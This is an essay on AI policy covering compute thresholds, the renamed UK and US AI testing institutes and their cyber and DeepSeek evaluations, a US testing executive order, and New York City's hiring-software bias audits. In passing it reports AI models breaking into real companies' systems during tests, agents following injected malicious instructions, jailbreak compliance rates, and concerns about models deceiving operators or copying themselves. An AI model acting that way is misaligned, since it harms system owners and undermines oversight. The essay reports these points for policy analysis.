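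The link between compute and capability had been weakening for some time. Epoch AI names several causes, including distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A small model can learn from a large one this way, but the usual formula counts only the arithmetic used to train the small one. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

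The disclosure also showed how little outsiders can tell about a model's training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, had previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the Californian threshold. After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Compute may be hard for a company to fake, but a regulator may have to ask the company whether a model exceeds the threshold.

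Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53. Nesov notes that the word "most" allows for the possibility that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But many of the law's duties apply to particular models. A Claude model below the threshold needs no transparency report of its own, and if it broke into another company's systems, as several AI models did during tests in 2026, California's incident-reporting rule would not cover the break-in. According to the Liberty Times (自由時報), McCandlish thinks compute still matters but governments should pay more attention to what models can do and how much AI research is done by AI.

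Some plans for an international agreement to slow AI down have a related problem. They depend on monitoring the large chip clusters used for frontier training, but backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, if they are not already. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban had similar trouble with monitoring underground explosions.

### A first filter, and which way to move it

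Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this evidence and still support thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using other methods to find out how dangerous those models are. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests.

Missing a dangerous model is worse, and the European law guards against this better than the Californian one because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵, whereas California has no such power over a model below 10²⁶. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a stronger argument against the American state laws than against thresholds in general.

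The largest models may also still need very large training runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods available since 2026 could produce an equally capable model with a third as many, or about 10²⁶. A better model would need more. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If they are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the strongest models but misses slightly weaker ones.

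More fundamentally, critics object that laws with thresholds rest on the assumption that capability comes mainly from ever larger pretraining runs. If much of it now comes from better methods, any fixed number will become a worse guide to capability each year, and a developer can improve its models without getting closer to the threshold. Europe and California let officials or legislators correct the number, but they need to know whether to raise or lower it.

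Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because better training methods will let developers build such a model with less compute. In time it may cover small companies and universities. If lawmakers want to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler found that training compute was growing fourfold a year, which makes the largest runs ten times larger in about twenty months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more companies that are no longer at the frontier.

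When California passed SB 53, its lawmakers worried more about covering too many developers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains the yearly review as a safeguard against "scope creep," since more models could cross the threshold as computing improves and investment grows. The review is meant to keep the definition "at the frontier." But according to a finding in the same law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. While the 10²⁶ threshold seemed to mark both the most advanced models and the most dangerous ones, the law's supporters did not have to choose which of these it was meant to identify. When it no longer marks both, supporters who want to prevent catastrophes have reason to lower it,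 while those who want to spare smaller companies have reason to raise it.

### Proposed repairs

In June 2026, six months before the disclosure, Anthropic proposed cutting the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵, a tenth of the current standard, 自由時報 reports. California's threshold would then match Europe's. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would make this change to SB 53 and also place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

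The lower threshold would mainly serve people who fear catastrophes, because it would bring many capable models back under the law. Epoch AI, whose count Rijo cites, knew of 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and far fewer above 10²⁶. Small companies would still escape the heaviest duties if the revenue test stays. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that rules for frontier laboratories favor those laboratories, and answers that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

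But a lower threshold may not stay effective for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, roughly the gain Nesov guesses for 2026, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress.

Capability tests would measure the risk of catastrophe more directly than compute thresholds do. A law could apply to any model that gives real help with a weapon or a cyberattack, however little compute went into it. Legislators could also write tests for present harms, such as how a chatbot treats a child in distress, which compute does not measure. But a developer cannot run these tests until it has a model, so it may not know before then whether the law applies to it. Someone would also have to decide which of the thousands of existing models to test, and a simple first filter such as a compute threshold is still useful for that.

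Some definitions compare models with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. This threshold rises as models improve, so nobody has to revise it. It suits people who want to regulate only the leading models. But a model that was dangerous when it came out would drop out of the definition once better models had been in wide use for a year, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

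OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki wants to slow the most advanced work rather than decide who must file reports. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a count of operations misses, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but saw drawbacks to a limit based on loss. According to Lorica, one drawback was that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

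Legislators could also base thresholds on the company instead of its individual models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a commission could adjust, alongside more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending and more than $1 billion raised for AI development.

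Criteria like these appeal to people with different aims. People who want the country to stay competitive like them because small companies can easily tell that they are exempt. People concerned about catastrophes like them because a company cannot escape the rules by training its models more efficiently. A revenue test would leave out a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell, while a test of research spending would include it. Neither test would cover a small group that fine-tuned a powerful open model for a bad purpose.

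Rules for companies can also cover work that the public never sees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a laboratory divides its compute. California officials recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such measures serve people who fear losing control of AI, since the dangerous step might happen inside a company before it releases anything.

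The Reason Foundation worries instead that developers may soon face a different definition of the frontier in each of a dozen states. It would prefer that all states follow the same national and international standards. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes permit.

Most of these repairs change little for people concerned with present harms, since they still single out the biggest developers or the strongest models. A trigger based on the number of users, or the number of children among them, would suit people with these concerns better. European law already lets the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model, but only for general-purpose models with capabilities near the frontier.

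## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

A compute threshold can identify which models to examine more closely, but someone still has to test them. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute for this in November 2023, and the United States set up its own under President Biden. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and gave them new statements of purpose. The testing continued, which shows that a measure can survive a change in its official aim.

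### The founding aims

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its first evaluations would probably cover four subjects: whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons; how well developers' safeguards held up; signs that people might lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself; and harm to society, including biased answers, discrimination, invasions of privacy and psychological effects.

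People with almost any aim could find something to support in that list. In the foreword, the minister acknowledged that some risks were already hurting people and that others were "more contentious." The government also expected safer AI to be adopted faster, which would help the economy. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tools for checking training data for bias. It also said developers would no longer be left to judge the safety of their own models, and Common Sense Media later made a similar demand. But the institute was not a regulator, and it would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

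The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2024 the department published the institute's strategy, which rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department also said it hoped that the rules for AI would come from societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust," which appealed both to people who cared about rights and to those who cared about which countries would lead. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

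### What changed with the names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would now be called the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech." It also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

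Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change." In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had "always focused on." This claim is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which included harm to society as one of the four subjects, but it may fairly describe how the staff had spent their time. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

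In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle wrote that other programs in the department were still working to reduce bias, including a competition for ways to make AI fairer. He also wrote that loss of control remained within the institute's remit, warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The American change, in June 2025, went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." CAISI would still test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors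 in foreign systems and track international competition. Its other duties were to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure "US dominance" of international standards.

Both governments kept their tests for weapons and cyberattack risks and moved away from work on bias. Britain also added work on criminal uses of AI, while the United States added tests of rival countries' models. The American statement does not mention loss of control over AI, and it is unclear whether officials would consider that risk "demonstrable."

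Neither announcement mentioned staff cuts. In the British announcement, Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working with the institute. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though it later renegotiated them to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

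### Can this model attack a network?

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could break into computer systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag." Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

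Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts and let it process up to 100 million tokens in each. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

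Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can do the task, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff trying to stop the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network.

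Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment. Within weeks, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

For people who want to prevent catastrophes, the evaluation was a success because it gave a warning. The AI Security Institute used the results to urge organizations to install security updates and control who has access to their systems. An American official worried about China could be pleased that an American company had built the model. People worried about discrimination or lonely teenagers learned nothing from the evaluation. They might be more interested in the institute's research, published the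 same month, on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI has often compared Chinese models with American ones in its published evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

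Those figures would be useful to anyone worried about misuse, whatever they think of China. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. The Action Plan had recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its framework for AI risks, yet CAISI, an office within NIST, was now measuring one kind of misinformation. Lutnick summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates."

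A result that pleases the minister in charge may still be correct, but it makes the design of the test more important. CAISI explained its design in more detail when it tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

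p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight, and converted the abilities into points. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are roughly 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

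DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese model eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models each scored 96 percent on one of the mathematics contests. On PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent.

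CAISI has never published the PortBench tasks, so developers cannot have trained their models on them. That makes PortBench a better test of general skill than a public benchmark, but outsiders cannot repeat it. The lag would also be shorter if mathematics counted for more in the weighting. Still, CAISI does not seem to have been just looking for a flattering number. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of the seven benchmarks.

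An official who wants the United States to stay ahead sees the eight-month gap between American and Chinese models as a lead, and hopes the next test shows a longer one. To someone who fears catastrophe, the gap is more like a deadline, because if it holds, a dangerous skill that first appears in an American model will appear about eight months later in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

The two institutes ran one test that served both aims. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The real gap may be wider, since the later steps need more work and specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3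 completes simulated network attack*. In a separate test on 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for about 20.

Although all this would reassure someone who worries about American leadership, Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights a few days later. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks. Stronger ones might not have helped for long, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

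### What the scores can and cannot show

Passing a well-designed test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the British institute expected it to do better with more. Developers may also keep training a model after the government has tested it, which can make a large difference, as it did with the newer version of Mythos Preview.

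Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. The British institute measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and came close to a perfect score on some of the tests. When every strong model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which model is more dangerous, or by how much.

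Judging real-world danger from a score is harder still. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays an argument from skeptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to use it, or real networks may be much harder to attack than simulated ones. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Later in 2026, several models accidentally broke into real companies' systems during tests, so the ability is clearly not confined to simulations. It is still uncertain how well the models would do against a determined defender.

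### A voluntary framework and two withdrawn models

By spring 2026 Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in Washington, and the White House drafted an executive order on testing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the heads of the leading AI companies had been invited, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks had phoned that morning to object. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed because he took the risks seriously. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, partly because they distrusted Silicon Valley.

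Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in the draft. The government and selected "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could use early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order says that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

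The order also shifted power away from CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The decision depends on a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking might not qualify.

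Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which concludes that the voluntary program is really an involuntary licensing system. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, also calls it de facto licensing.

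People who seldom agree about regulation share this view. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the framework voluntary "in name only." The free-market ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned on the day of the signing that reviews could turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies.

The order does disclaim licensing, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under separate export powers. No law obliges a company to submit its model, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. The leading developers are also under pressure, according to Tillipman, because they all want to sell to the government and agencies can favor suppliers whose models have been through the review. The system may be less orderly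 than the word "licensing" suggests. An applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, whereas the order gives a developer no right to see the NSA's assessment and no means of appeal.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. Marcus (2026) saw the 132 pages that the government released in September and said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

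The administration declined to hand over the key documents at the end of October, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's list of withheld documents has 30 records totaling 60 pages, seven of which are the framework itself.

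The public can learn a lot about some tests and almost nothing about others. The British institute explains what it asked Mythos Preview to do, how many attempts it allowed and why the simulation was easier than real life. CAISI explains how it scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for most of its 40 or more earlier assessments under agreements with companies, the public knows little beyond how many there were. A week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they put the order into effect. By July it was publishing again, at least about Kimi K3.

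Tillipman accepts that some secrecy is necessary, because developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the standard. Without the standard, outsiders can't judge whether the NSA's threshold is sensible or whether the testers have missed a dangerous model. If the NSA designates only a few models, that may be because few are dangerous or because the test is poor.

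Conner also raises the unanswered question of whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and the public could lose one of its best sources of information about them.

### Survival or a change of purpose?

When Lutnick renamed the American institute, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. There are good reasons to support this view. Trump had revoked the Biden order on AI within hours of taking office, and Lutnick associated the old approach with censorship. An office with "safety" in its name and discrimination among its concerns might not have lasted. Under its new name, CAISI persuaded three more large companies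 to submit their models. But the institute might also have survived without the change, because the companies found the testing useful and might have defended it.

The argument is weaker for Britain. In his letter, Kyle gives no sign that the institute was in danger, and he says the new name is meant to meet the public's expectations of such a body.

Carvao (2025) thought the American name reflected a deeper change, from long-term risks and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all." CAISI's later work partly supports this. Much of its public work measures how far China is behind in AI, and it counts Chinese Communist Party talking points in models' answers but has no stated duty to look for discrimination. Yet the hacking tests it runs for national security are much the same as those someone worried about catastrophe would ask for.

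The British institute has changed less. It still studies how chatbots influence people, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on society's resilience to AI as well as on dangerous capabilities.

The two countries kept their tests for cyberattacks and weapons because the people who fear catastrophe and the people responsible for national security both wanted them. Fewer of the officials who rewrote the institutes' missions wanted tests for bias. People who had supported the institutes in the hope of reducing discrimination had no agreement they could hold anyone to, and in Britain they had to look to other programs for that work.

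## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The law addresses discrimination, the harm that the British and American institutes moved away from. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems before. Researchers and state auditors have since studied how the law works in practice.

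### What the auditor calculates

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part-time, or be a remote job attached to a city office. Software that only searches for possible candidates is exempt, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

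The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department that enforces the law defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software meets the definition only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program on similar applicants when only one needs an audit.

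An auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

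Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show a disparity that doesn't appear in the broader categories, but some contain very few people. In one of the department's examples, women do almost as well as men and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84, yet the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. Only 17 of them applied, and seven moved forward. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

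The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates and the ratios. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the software, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in American federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look into possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold, so an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking this law. The employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination, but the department refers complaints about that to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

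The audits also cover only race and sex, and are not required to check for age discrimination. In the first American case of discrimination by hiring software, which federal officials settled in 2023, a program had rejected all older applicants.

### Who wanted the audits

City council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill, which dates from February 2020 and became law in December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. Its best-documented aim is to reduce discrimination. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. In its *Testimony to New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), the think tank New America praised the committee considering the bill and stressed that fair hiring was essential to equal opportunity.

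Others emphasized transparency. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Raghavan (2020) said that hiring software was spreading, often with little public transparency. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society later described the law as making employers account openly for how their systems treat real job seekers.

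Some vendors had a commercial reason to support audits. Pymetrics, a New York company that sold game-like tests of job skills, lobbied for the law and already published fairness audits. The AI Now Institute (2020), a research group critical of the industry, told the council that vendors' customers are employers, not workers. Several vendors offered to pay their customers' legal costs arising from the software. A good audit would help a vendor reassure those customers, whether or not it helped applicants.

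Many of the law's critics had the same aim as its sponsor. In a letter to Cumbo, civil rights and labor groups commended her for taking on discriminatory software but wanted employers and vendors to correct the disparities they found, as well as measure them (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Int. 1894-2020*, 2020). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020) also testified that the definition of the software was "artificially narrow" and missed simpler programs already in use. By April 2021, a group of labor and civil society organizations had given up on audits and asked for a complete moratorium on the software. They argued that the bill would give Silicon Valley a rubber stamp (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Intro 1894-2020*, 2021).

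Businesses objected mostly while the department was writing the rules. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that independent audits were not feasible because AI auditing was too new. After a first round of comments from employers, vendors, law firms and advocates, the department narrowed its definition of the software "to ensure greater focus."

Local Law 144 was thus only partly an incompletely theorized agreement. People who wanted fairer hiring, people who wanted applicants to know about the software, and vendors with good results to show could all support it. But the sharpest dispute was between people who shared an aim. Cumbo and the groups that asked for a moratorium all wanted less discrimination, but they disagreed about whether publishing ratios would reduce it.

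The bill originally would have prohibited the sale of unaudited software, according to a letter from CDIA (2021), a trade association for the consumer data industry. The final law puts the duty on employers rather than vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that a city can regulate the employers within it but not software developers based elsewhere. But most employers lease their hiring software, so the law makes them responsible for a product that neither they nor their auditors can fully inspect.

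### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or took on many interns. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a keen job seeker might, but did not apply for anything. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

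The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among the 391 employers. Some of these employers had no openings in New York at the time, but the results were similar for the 267 that had openings, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

The researchers found no audit on the websites of about 95 percent of employers, but some of these employers may not have been breaking the law. An employer may not use such software at all. It may use the software but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or believe it gives too little. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or had one done and kept it private. (A missing notice has one more innocent explanation, since employers may send notices by mail or email.) Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call this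 uncertainty "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The study is fairly strong evidence that the law was not yet giving applicants much information, although the sample leaned toward professional jobs and the students searched only about four months after enforcement began. The students often failed to find a document after clicking through 17 or more pages. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its software. None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its figures well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply.

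### The Comptroller's test calls

The city should have been better able than a class of students to find violations. But Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The agency had also received few complaints.

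In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement and found one reason for the silence. The Comptroller's staff had called 311, the city's hotline, pretending to have complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

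The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the department had reviewed only companies that had at least tried to comply. That was a poor way to look for offenders, given how many doubts there were about even these companies.

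The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department had arranged for the city's technology office to advise on difficult cases, but did not consistently ask for that advice when deciding whether a program fell under the law.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints never reached the department. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of outside expertise. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged.

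Enforcement may have become stricter since then. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and the city has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

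### Has discrimination fallen?

Stricter enforcement would put more audits on employers' websites, but it might not show whether the law reduces discrimination. Wright and colleagues think people should judge the law by whether it does, and they conclude that its design prevents anyone from knowing.

If the average published ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.95 over five years, readers could not tell from the figures alone whether the software had become fairer, or whether employers with bad results had stopped publishing them or decided that the law did not apply to their companies.

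Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many programs on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software there.

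An employer can save money by keeping a bad audit private. The maximum fines for one violation total $547,500 over a full year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a federal case or private lawsuit that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio. But a minimum alone might make the problem worse, because an employer that failed would have even more reason to hide its audit. The minimum would work better if employers had less freedom to decide whether they needed an audit. Wright and colleagues also propose covering any system that gives applicants a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it.

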